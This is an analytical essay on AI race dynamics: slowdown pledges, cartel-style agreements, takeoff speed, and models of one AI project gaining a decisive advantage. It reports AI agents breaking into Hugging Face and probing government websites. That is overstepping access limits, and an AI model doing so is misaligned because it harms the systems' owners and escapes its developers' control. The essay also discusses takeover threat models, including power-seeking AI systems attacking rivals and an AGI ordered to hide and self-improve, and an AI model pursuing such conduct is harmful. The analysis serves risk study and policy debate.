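In February 2026, Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy much as the argument predicts. The policy sets out the precautions Anthropic will take as its models improve, and it had included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the model, the leader's caution also depends on its lead.

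OpenAI nevertheless paused training on its own later in the year. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it stopped some of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until the end of the month, according to its *Path to Astra*. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after agents probed government websites. But these pauses are weak evidence of what a company will give up for safety when nothing has gone wrong. A company whose agents have just broken into someone else's computers has lawsuits and regulators to worry about, so stopping may have been in OpenAI's own interest.

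Anthropic's delay in November is a better test because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January to improve the model's alignment and better protect it from theft. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and Chinese models usually trail them by a year at most. A six-week delay is half the length of a three-month lead.

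The delay slowed the company much less than that suggests. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security but continued smaller-scale research. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which wants a much longer slowdown.

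Outsiders also can't check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. It notes that Anthropic's October filing for its stock market listing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and warned investors that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors. The post still accepts that something was postponed, since a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

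Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, but Tech Trenches reports that the company also joined a stock index that day, so index funds had to buy the shares. The rise is therefore weak evidence that delaying does a company little harm. Better evidence comes from earlier in the year, when Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", though he has reason to emphasize the sacrifice. If he is right, Anthropic gave up part of its lead in the same months that it made pausing conditional on having one.

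Anthropic's rivals don't seem to have slowed down with it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article about Amodei's proposals, says that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google must have trained those models earlier, so the releases are poor evidence of how it would react to a rival's pause. But they fit the view that one company's pause delays the frontier only until the next company catches up.

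### Calls for a slowdown

People in the industry say competition makes it hard to slow down. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which said that each company and country "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI research. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan.

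On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed the idea within nine hours. They didn't agree to any specific action. A few days later, Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed competition, profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles. At the end of the month, the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves.

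On 30 November, Amodei, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis and OpenAI all called for limits. Amodei wanted Congress to impose them by law. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay brought no new laws and no real enforcement.

The events of 2026 support the claim that competition makes it harder for developers to be cautious, but they are weaker evidence that diffusion is responsible. Anthropic's closest rivals are a few large American companies, which would still compete if nobody else could build a frontier model. Executives also have commercial reasons to ask for rules. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because startups can't absorb the costs that large companies can. His objection doesn't explain why the companies would delay their own models, but it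 is a reason to treat their account of competitive pressure with caution.

### How many developers have to agree

If one developer's pause can delay the frontier only by the length of its lead, a longer delay requires an agreement. To delay the frontier by a year, the agreement has to cover every developer less than a year behind. By Amodei's estimate, that includes all the leading American companies and probably some Chinese ones. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and so would probably require an international agreement.

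The faster AI capabilities spread, the more companies have to join a delay for it to work. The leading companies can delay the frontier by six months on their own if followers trail by 12 months, but followers who trail by only four months will overtake them before the six months are over unless they join too.

Each additional party also makes an agreement harder to keep. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, recalls Thomas Schelling's point that in a larger group each member gains less from its own restraint, while the temptation to cheat stays the same. Economists' standard model of a price cartel puts a number on a similar problem. Suppose $n$ developers share a profit of 1 each year as long as they all keep to the agreed pace. A developer that secretly speeds up takes the whole profit for one year, and then the agreement collapses and nobody earns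 anything from it. If each developer values next year's profit at $\delta$ times this year's, honesty pays when

$$\frac{1/n}{1-\delta} \ge 1, \quad \text{or} \quad \delta \ge 1-\frac{1}{n}$$

Two developers need $\delta$ to be at least 0.5, five need 0.8 and ten need 0.9. Developers who expect the race to end soon put little value on later profits, so agreements are hardest to keep when takeoff looks fast.

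The cartel model also assumes that everyone discovers the cheating within a year. Dasdan notes that cooperation in repeated games requires players who are patient, can't foresee the game's end, and can observe one another's actions. Outsiders currently can't see when a company starts pretraining. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that communities can protect shared resources such as fisheries when the group is small, its boundaries are clear, and members can monitor and punish one another. A few frontier companies might meet those conditions with outside inspectors, but a hundred developers in twenty countries almost certainly wouldn't.

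An agreement among competitors to slow down may also break cartel law, according to UA.News' Chinese edition, which reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful. A law requiring everyone to slow down would avoid this problem, but a government would then set the pace, which is less decentralized.

Amodei wants new rules to cover only companies at or near the frontier, but hasn't said where the line should be. If a regulator sets it at a fixed level of capability, more developers will cross it every year as capabilities spread. If the line moves with the frontier, the number of regulated developers stays small, but the rules no longer cover developers whose models were dangerous enough to regulate last year.

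### Two giants or a crowd

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce the danger by merging. Supporters of decentralization can reply that mergers might leave two hostile superpowers, each with one giant project, which could be worse than many competing companies. In the model, a larger group of teams can be safer than a smaller one if its enmity, or how much each team minds losing to another, is much lower. When teams know everyone's capability and $\mu=2$, five teams with an enmity of 0.4 have a 39 percent risk of disaster, compared with 42 percent for two teams with an enmity of 1.

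The model also leaves out war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race between the United States and China could lead to war, besides the risk that the other side wins or that humans lose control. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive lead may attack first. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research, but they think this would change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. They also point out that AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides could enter a war expecting to win.

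This comparison does little to support decentralization unless decentralization would remove the superpowers. The United States and China would still be rivals if there were fifty AI companies, and each could take over the companies on its territory. Two states may also find it easier to reach an agreement than fifty companies would, since each has only one other party to watch. The comparison works best against a plan to merge all AI developers into two national projects, because it suggests that the added enmity could outweigh the benefit of having fewer teams.

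Another reply is that developers with little chance of winning have less reason to race. In AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Eric Drexler argues that no state can be confident of winning, because it doesn't know what its rivals have, what they have stolen, or whether better AI will lead to military strength. He thinks this uncertainty should push states toward cooperation. He also warns that if it became clear who was winning, the losing side might take extreme measures, perhaps including using nuclear weapons.

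A small chance of winning should discourage new competitors. If the prize is worth 100, entering costs 10 and every entrant has an equal chance, an eleventh company would expect to lose money. But the ten companies already in the race have spent their entry cost, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a small chance of winning makes teams less careful. Drexler's argument is therefore stronger as a reason not to enter a race than as a reason to expect caution from those already in one.

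### Leads that are hard to keep

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that a lead is also worth less than it seems, since competitors can steal or copy models, or sabotage the leader's data centers. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only level five is enough to stop the most capable states. If the spread of models makes leads hard to keep, a developer has less to gain by racing.

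Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the usual case for racing with a payoff table. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer neither racing to both racing. They argue that catastrophic risks reduce the payoff for both racing from 2 to 1. That makes a race worse for both sides, but each still has an incentive to join it, since 1 is better than 0.

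The incentive changes if racing alone is worth less than 3. Suppose it is worth 2, because a lead soon disappears. Then a side does best by holding back if the other does, and by racing only if the other races. Let $q$ be the probability that the other side holds back. Holding back is worth $3q$ on average and racing is worth $2q+(1-q)$, so holding back is better when

$$3q > q+1, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{1}{2}$$

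Diffusion reduces the reward for racing, but it also adds developers who might race anyway. Suppose that a single racer is enough to spoil the agreement and that each developer independently has a 90 percent chance of holding back. With two developers, that is enough for each to trust the other. With ten, the chance that the other nine all hold back is only 39 percent, so each developer does better by racing. On the same assumptions, at most seven developers could trust one another.

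This reply also applies better to states than to companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write about races for a decisive strategic advantage, but a company can profit from a lead of a few months without dominating anyone. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November stock market listing and has to justify that price to investors whether or not its lead lasts.

Competition can also make companies more careful. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's good practices to attract staff and customers. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. This works only if candidates have several employers to choose from, which is a reason to have more developers.

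Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Zvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws its rivals into racing toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices, and that even its best practices are inadequate. Candidates can reward a company for visible practices, such as admitting outside evaluators, but are less likely to notice that it gave its safety researchers three months with a model when they needed six.

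## Does a slow takeoff spread power or entrench those already ahead?

If AI advances slowly for technical reasons, everyone gets extra time, which competing developers find hard to create by slowing down voluntarily. A decentralized strategy relies on followers, defenders and regulators using that time well. But the companies and states that already lead in AI get the same extra time, and they start with more money, computing power and customers.

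### What time buys

According to *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, OpenAI bases its strategy on the assumption that the safest path is one where AGI arrives soon but takeoff is slow and continuous.

Developers learn a lot about alignment by building a model, finding out how it misbehaves and training a better one. If each round takes six months, a three-year takeoff allows six rounds and a four-month takeoff allows none. If every round removed half of the remaining faults, six rounds would leave fewer than 2 percent of them. But new models bring new faults, and developers can only fix what they notice and understand. Still, a slow takeoff makes it more likely that developers can learn from minor accidents before a disaster happens. OpenAI tightened its safeguards after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and the same mistake with a far stronger system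 would have done more harm.

Agreeing to use an alignment method can take longer than finding one that works. Other developers have to accept that they need it, and standards bodies and legislatures often take years to require it. A two-year takeoff may give researchers enough time to find a method but leave too little time for others to adopt or require it.

Slower progress also spaces out new threats. Suppose defenders need eight months to deploy each new protection and can work on only one at a time. If a new kind of attack appears every four months, they deploy three protections in two years while six attacks appear. If one appears every twelve months, they deploy each protection before the next attack appears. Even then, attackers who rely on open-weight models may still be able to carry out an attack some months before the protection against it is ready.

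Followers gain because copying is easier than inventing. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) points to the rapid growth of Japan and China in the twentieth century, when both could adopt technologies developed elsewhere. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. According to Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, if takeoff is very fast, the leading country's rivals may not notice in time to respond, but if it is slow enough, they may follow so closely that the leader never gains a decisive strategic advantage. Delaney adds that China's shortage of computing power might keep it behind even if it had the same models as the United States.

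### How time helps incumbents

A company that earns more from its models this year can buy more chips for next year's. It may also have better algorithms, which get more out of each chip, so it can afford to outbid its rivals for them. Scale helps too, because training a model costs the same however many people use it. If training costs $1 billion, a company with 100 million customers has to recover $10 from each, and a company with 5 million has to recover $200.

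Customers also supply data. A company whose agents work in ten thousand offices finds out about mistakes that laboratory tests would miss and can train its next model to avoid them.

Regulation favors large companies in a similar way. If safety audits cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of it on audits, while a company with $100 million spends half. A slow takeoff gives legislatures time to write rules that keep out reckless developers, but those rules may also keep out small, careful ones.

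Leaders gain their most direct advantage from using AI in AI research. A company can reserve its best model for its own researchers and sell an older one. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as a year earlier. If a follower with weaker tools managed a speedup of 1.5, after twelve months the leader would have made as much progress as 22.8 months at the old pace would have brought, and the follower as much as 18. The gap would have grown by almost five months of progress at the old pace, minus whatever the follower could copy.

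Most of these advantages take time to work, because a company must collect revenue before spending it and legislatures must pass a law before anyone can comply with it. In a takeoff of a few weeks, an incumbent would gain little from any of them except AI research. A slow takeoff therefore reduces the danger of a sudden leap but gives the commercial advantages longer to grow.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report by the economist Tobias Sytsma for the research organization RAND, models two competing economies and the gaps between them in technology, deployment and hardware. In the model, better technology leads to wider deployment, the leader learns from deployment how to improve its technology, and the profits pay for more hardware. Imitation and the difficulty of expanding quickly limit the lead. Sytsma simulated thousands of combinations of assumptions and found two recurring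 outcomes. Either the follower catches up, or the feedback passes a threshold and even a modest lead grows into extreme dominance.

A much simpler model shows why time can have such different effects. Let $g$ be the size of the leader's advantage, $f$ the fraction by which feedback widens it each year, and $d$ the fraction by which imitation narrows it:

$$g_{t+1} = (1+f-d)\,g_t$$

| Feedback $f$ | Imitation $d$ | Advantage after 2 years (start = 1) | After 10 years |
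|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.44 | 6.2 |

A longer takeoff magnifies whichever force is stronger. It spreads power if imitation outpaces feedback, and concentrates power if feedback outpaces imitation.

In Sytsma's simulations, learning from deployment or reinvesting profits could be enough for dominance, even without an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. Followers did much better if they acted while the gap was still small, and they had more success against leads from deployment and investment than against leads from an intelligence explosion. The model assumes that AI can replace human labor completely and that people can deploy it reliably, and it leaves out alignment failures. Even when alignment is this easy, diffusion has to be strong enough to prevent entrenchment.

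### Kokotajlo's argument and its mistake

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a slow takeoff. He started from Paul Christiano's view that the arrival of advanced AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo thought that since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else, such as the Germany of 1939 attacking the world of 1910, could probably have conquered the world. With progress 10 to 100 times faster, the lead required would shrink to between about four months and three years. Technology projects often have leads that long, and he thought an AI project could keep one for a few years by hiding its discoveries. He put the chance of this at 30 percent or more.

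A weakness in the German example is that the oil and steel industries of 1910 could not have supplied the army of 1939, so its tanks might have run out of fuel before they won. An AI company has a similar weakness because it depends on power stations and chip factories that it doesn't own.

Critics also pointed out that hiding technology costs money. A company that sells its inventions can spend the proceeds on more research, so one that hoards them should fall behind. Kokotajlo replied that investors had already funded unprofitable AI laboratories for years. This funding may become inadequate if AI makes the rest of the economy boom, because today's rich investors would soon be small by comparison. Governments wouldn't have this problem, since they can tax the boom. A company could also earn revenue by renting out a model without revealing how it works.

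In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo explains what he calls his big mistake, which none of the critics had found. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. A project with 300 secret ideas is three years ahead if the field discovers 100 ideas a year, but less than four months ahead if the field discovers 1,000. Even if the leader hides another 100 ideas as the field speeds up, it is only about five months ahead.

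He imagines two identical cars entering a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, those discoveries act like a strong wind pushing both cars equally, and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. When progress speeds up tenfold, keeping a three-year lead is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century.

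Kokotajlo did not completely abandon the conclusion. He thought a company known to be ahead could still lengthen its lead by attracting talent and investment and by lobbying for rules that hold back its competitors. He also thought that a company that did 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. It wouldn't have to defeat its government in a war if it could take control through lobbying and activism. Christiano had agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could.

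A slow takeoff protects against a decisive lead to the extent that many projects contribute to progress and publish what they find. That protection weakens as a single company does more of the research in secret.

### Could one country or company outgrow the rest?

A country might also become dominant without attacking anyone, simply by growing faster. At present, large and small economies can grow at the same rate, so their relative sizes stay the same. Forethought, a research organization, argues that this could change if AI can do nearly all work. Countries could then turn output into more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output, so growth itself would speed up. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect a significant acceleration. Its illustration uses the equation

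$$Y(t)=\frac{Y_0}{1-kY_0t}$$

in which a country's growth rate is proportional to its output. Suppose one economy is twice as large as another and they start out growing at 6 and 3 percent a year. The larger one is about three times as large after 8 years, 5.5 times after 13 and 26 times after 16. Nobody expects the equation to hold indefinitely, since it soon implies infinite output, but for a while a lead in size compounds.

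Trade makes it harder for a single country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the other countries traded with one another, they would form a bloc three times as large and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. Forethought thinks AI could take the United States past half, since Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution and a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

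A country trying to outgrow the rest of the world would have to stop others from copying its technology, and Forethought considers this the strongest objection to its argument. American AI companies would earn a great deal by selling their services to, for example, German manufacturers, which already have factories and skilled workers. The new robots would then be built in Germany, and German engineers could take them apart. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that American companies wanted to make, and accept lower output in the short run. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could succeed, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely version is an alliance that extends today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

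Kokotajlo disagreed in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*. He argued that if a country with superintelligent AI made progress 100 times faster than normal, foreign engineers would still take months or years to copy a product, which would be obsolete by then. Tom Davidson, who wrote the piece for Forethought, replied that AI should speed up copying as much as inventing. They partly settled this when they noticed that they had assumed different things about the country doing the copying. A country such as Germany can copy quickly if its AI is nearly as good as the leader's, but not if it has only human engineers.

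They still disagreed about how much time the follower would have. Davidson expected a burst of progress in AI software to stall. He thought building factories and robots might then take many more years, during which laggards would get good AI and catch up. Kokotajlo thought the software and industrial phases would overlap, and that within six months the leader could own more than half of the industrial capacity that mattered for growth. Davidson also thought that companies such as ASML, the Dutch firm that makes essential chip-making machines, could demand a large share of the profits or wait and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo expected a superintelligent system to get around them by hacking, hostile takeovers, or paying their suppliers to switch sides.

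A single company would find it harder to outgrow the world than a country would. Forethought estimates that the world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion. If a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquired $1 trillion of it and doubled that every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson estimated that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI. At that rate, the company would need nearly nine years to overtake the rest of the world, even if nobody else built anything, and its monopoly would have to last the whole time. He later added that faster doubling looked more plausible if the company first went through an explosion in AI software. He still considers it plausible but unlikely that a company would outgrow the world.

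A country might make a temporary lead permanent by claiming energy in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest while ahead would keep its advantage after others had matched its technology. Forethought leaves open whether other countries would let a leading country take more than its share.

### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one or several powerful AI systems will survive if they try to disable one another. They assume that each system plans strategically and seeks power. Their Lag-Attack-Defense model uses four lengths of time. $T$ is the length of takeoff, which here starts when a system comes into existence and ends when it is acting freely and can plan an attack or a defense. $L$ is the lag between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's.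 $A$ is the time needed to prepare an attack, and $D$ is the time needed to prepare a defense.

The leader can attack at time $T+A$. The follower is protected from time $L+T+D$. The leader therefore prevails if

$$T+A < L+T+D, \quad \text{or} \quad A < L+D$$

Takeoff time is the same for the leader and the follower, so it cancels out. The follower is at a disadvantage because it has to catch up as well as prepare its defense.

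Nobody knows these times, but a rough idea of their order is enough to give a minimum probability that one system wins. The leader wins if either the lag or the defense time is longer than the attack time. In one example, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects the lag to last months and attack and defense to take days, with defense about twice as fast as attack.

| Order, from longest to shortest | Does the leader prevail? | Probability in the example |
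|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defense | Yes | 0.70 |
| Lag, defense, attack | Yes | 0.20 |
| Defense, attack, lag | Yes | 0.01 |
| Defense, lag, attack | Yes | 0.01 |
| Attack, lag, defense | Depends on the exact times | 0.04 |
| Attack, defense, lag | Depends on the exact times | 0.04 |

The four cases in which the leader is certain to win have a combined probability of 0.92. The leader's overall chance of winning is at least that high, because the leader can also win when the attack takes longest. For example, if the attack takes five days, the lag is four days and the defense takes three, the leader strikes two days before the follower is ready.

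Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat the lag ($L$), the attack time ($A$) and the defense time ($D$) as independent, normally distributed quantities. The leader prevails if $L+D-A$ is above zero. In one example, the lag averages 15 with a standard deviation of 3, the attack time averages 30 with a standard deviation of 3, and the defense time averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1. $L+D-A$ then has an average of $15+3-30=-12$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{9+1+9}\approx 4.4$. Zero is about 2.75 standard deviations above the average, so the probability that the leader prevails is about 0.003. If the lag averages 60, the attack time 6 and the defense time 3, the probability is close to 1.

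In this model, a short lag and a quick defense can substitute for each other because only the sum of the lag and the defense time matters. The table varies the averages of these two while keeping the average attack time at 30 and all the standard deviations the same.

| Average lag | Average defense time | Probability that the leader prevails |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.05 |
| 15 | 8 | 0.05 |
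| 25 | 3 | 0.32 |
| 15 | 13 | 0.32 |

Five extra days of lag do the same damage as a defense that takes five days longer. A world with mediocre diffusion could therefore survive with excellent defenses. But if the lag is longer than the attack time, even an instant defense comes too late, because the leader attacks before the follower finishes its takeoff.

### When takeoff speed matters again

A slow takeoff still matters to a decentralized strategy despite the cancellation. In the model, takeoff can end before a system is superintelligent, and the years people spend improving computer security and installing air filters can shorten $D$ without counting toward $T$. Progress without jumps also tends to shorten the lag. If capabilities advance in unpredictable leaps, the second developer may wait a long time for the leap that the leader has already made.

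Speed also changes the three remaining quantities. Suppose the lag is 15 days, an attack takes 30 days and a defense takes 3. The follower needs 18 days to respond, so it survives. If better AI makes both attack and defense three times as fast but the lag stays at 15 days, the attack takes 10 days and the follower needs 16, so the leader prevails. If the lag also shrinks to a third, the follower needs only 6 days and survives. As in Kokotajlo's correction, the outcome depends on whether leads shorten as fast as everything else.

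The two systems may not have equally long takeoffs either. If the leader's takes $T_1$ and the follower's $T_2$, the condition becomes

$$A < L+D+(T_2-T_1)$$

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that an aligned system might be slower because alignment puts extra constraints on it. If a careful follower in the same example needed 15 more days for its takeoff than the leader, its total would rise from 18 days to 33, and it would lose to an attack that takes 30 days. A careful leader would give up part of its lead, and a reckless follower that skipped enough steps could finish first and become the attacker.

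The shape of takeoff matters if attacks can partly succeed. Bostrom gives the example of a project with a six-month lead over its rival that needs nine months to reach the point where its AI drives its own improvement, and another three to reach superintelligence. It reaches superintelligence three months before the rival's AI starts driving its own improvement. In the simple model, the shape of takeoff makes no difference because an attack either fully succeeds or fails. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that it would matter if the chance of success depended on how much more capable the attacker was.

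The simple model also assumes that the leader always attacks. A system that weighs its chances will attack if the probability of victory $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{u_{\text{leave alone}}-u_{\text{fail}}}{u_{\text{win}}-u_{\text{fail}}}$$

where each $u$ is how much the system values that outcome. Suppose it values victory at 100 and peace at 60. If a failed attack is worth 50, it attacks whenever its chance of winning is above 20 percent. If failure is worth 0, because the others would retaliate or stop trading with it, the threshold rises to 60 percent. Followers, in contrast, nearly always defend, since an undefended system that is attacked loses everything.

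Uncertainty about who is ahead makes attacks less attractive. A system that may be behind risks being destroyed while it prepares to attack, so it has more reason to defend. Ignorance also helps in Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, where teams are safest if they know nobody's capability, including their own.

More competitors help too, because the leader has to divide its resources among several attacks, all of which must succeed. But if all followers take equally long to defend and the leader can attack them all at once, the nearest one is the hardest to beat, and a leader that can defeat it can defeat the rest. A twentieth developer then adds little safety unless it shortens the gap between the leader and its nearest follower or draws off some of the leader's resources. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn that more projects make it harder for people to agree not to build dangerous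 systems, or to detect and disable them.

The model in *The Polarity Problem* leaves out bargaining. One commenter on the paper suggested that AI systems might make agreements they cannot break. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that a follower could trust such a deal, because the leader would still gain by attacking after the follower made concessions. They concede that large gains from trade might keep the peace. The same commenter expected more realistic models to favor the leader, which can use information and resources in ways that don't fit into "attack" or "defend". The model also covers only a single encounter between AI systems. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a conflict between AI and humanity would be more like a conventional war and would need a different model.

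### Who has led and who is paying

Epoch AI found that the lead in AI capability changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks. If early success made a company unbeatable, one company should be holding the lead by now. The count is fairly good evidence that, among the top companies, the advantages of being ahead haven't yet outweighed rivals' ability to imitate the leader. It is weaker evidence about the future, because AI has only recently begun to do much of the work in AI research, and companies don't release everything they have.

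Seventeen changes in the lead also don't mean 17 different leaders. If three companies each held the lead a third of the time, there would be three leaders whether it changed hands three times or a hundred. Rotation among a few firms shows that they compete with one another, but not whether other firms can join them.

Spending gives a better idea of the cost of joining the frontier. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up from about $410 billion the year before. That is an average of about $180 billion each, and although not all of it goes to AI, very few governments could match it. Several of these firms also rent computing power to rival AI developers. A company can trail the frontier cheaply by copying, as the open-weight developers do, but keeping up with it is increasingly limited to organizations that can raise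 tens of billions of dollars a year.

The supply of chips is even more concentrated. According to the United Nations University (UNU), Nvidia supplies more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly every leading AI chip. These suppliers could limit the power of AI companies by selling to all of them, as Davidson hopes. But a government can also use them to cut off a rival's access, as existing export controls do.

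The Lag-Attack-Defense model shows how several companies can compete at the top while everyone else remains vulnerable. Suppose an attack takes 90 days to prepare and a defense takes 20. A leading company that trails the frontier by 50 days is protected after 70 days, before the attack comes. A developer that is 120 days behind, roughly the measured lag of open-weight models, needs 140 days, which is too late. Faster defense wouldn't save it, because the attack comes 30 days before it can begin to defend itself. It would have to shorten its lag or rely on protection others had already put in place.

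## Does easy alignment make wide access safer?

A developer too far behind to protect itself depends on the restraint of whoever is ahead. If alignment is easy, that restraint has to come from people, because each AI system does what its owner wants. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, considers where this would lead in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*. He assumes that developers succeed at alignment, and he argues in four steps:

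1. The first aligned AGIs will follow the orders of the people who control them.
2. If takeoff is fairly slow, those people will not stop others from building AGI.
3. AGIs will therefore multiply, and they will soon be able to improve themselves.
4. Eventually someone will order an AGI to hide, improve itself and take over, and whoever does this first will probably win.

The result could be extinction or a permanent dictatorship. The argument resembles the vulnerable world hypothesis, with obedient AI as the invention that people can't safely share. It is awkward for supporters of a decentralized strategy because it ends in disaster even if they are right about slow takeoff, wide diffusion and easy alignment. This is because Herd doesn't expect defenders to keep up with an attacker whose AI can invent new weapons.

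### Will the first systems take orders?

Herd thinks the people who run AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to the average of everyone's. They also have a legitimate reason to build systems that follow instructions. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, he argues that developers of such systems don't have to define human values precisely, and can ask a system what it is about to do and correct it while it is still fairly weak.

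In a later post, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd accepts that developers will probably mix obedience with training to refuse harmful requests. He now considers obedience harder to achieve than he first thought, but even more likely to be developers' goal. Refusals mainly restrict customers, so the first step is still plausible for the developers themselves.

*Intent alignment seems incoherent* raises the more basic objection that it isn't clear what "the operator's intent" refers to, since people have conflicting urges and groups have even more. A system that worked out what its operator would want after long reflection would be following something close to the operator's values. Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* suggests a less demanding standard. He thinks a system with long-term goals of its own could be dangerous if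 those goals were even slightly wrong, but a system that only has to follow instructions safely can tolerate more error. If an instruction is unclear, the system can ask what it means.

### Will their owners stop others?

Writers on AI risk use "pivotal act" for a drastic step that keeps everyone else from building dangerous AI. Herd originally thought the first owners of AGI would probably not attempt one. In a slow takeoff, an early AGI could not do anything spectacular. It would have to break into rival projects' computers to sabotage them, then monitor the world for new projects. That could fail or start a nuclear war, and the people in charge might not dare to try. A government would be more likely to try, but also more likely to provoke another nuclear power.

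Herd changed his mind within two days, after discussing the post with readers. He now thinks the danger of letting it spread is so obvious that the first group or groups to control AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one.

Critics of the original version pointed out that if whoever attacks first wins, then the first owner can win too, so stopping everyone else can't be that hard. Herd's best answer is that stopping them could be feasible but terrible, so cautious owners may put it off until it would kill far more people, and a worse person may then attack first. This doesn't fully resolve the tension, because if the leader is too weak to stop its rivals, one of those rivals may later be too weak to defeat all the others.

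The revision also means that a decentralized world may never come about, because the first owners act while there are still few of them. In the original version, it comes about and then destroys itself. Herd would rather see decentralization prevented by agreement. In his later post, he calls early government control of AGI the one realistic way to limit its spread, and he notes that the United States and Russia cooperated against nuclear proliferation when they had similar reasons not to.

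### How long until someone gives the order?

Suppose AGI does spread, and each of $n$ owners independently has a probability $p$ of ordering a catastrophic attack in any given year. The chance that at least one of them does so within $T$ years is

$$1-(1-p)^{nT}$$

If $p$ is 0.1 percent, the chance over 50 years is about 36 percent with nine owners and more than 99 percent with a hundred. Herd makes the same point with nuclear weapons. Humanity has survived the nuclear standoff so far, but only nine states have taken part in it. He thinks people could survive with a handful of superintelligent systems under a few governments, though "not indefinitely". This fits the formula, under which any constant yearly risk eventually becomes a near certainty.

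The weakest assumption is that the yearly risk from each owner stays the same whatever the other owners do. An order to attack leads to catastrophe only if nobody stops it, and an owner who expects to fail is less likely to give the order. But if the number of owners rises from ten to a thousand and each is as likely to attack as before, the share of attacks that succeed must fall to a hundredth of its earlier level to keep the total risk constant.

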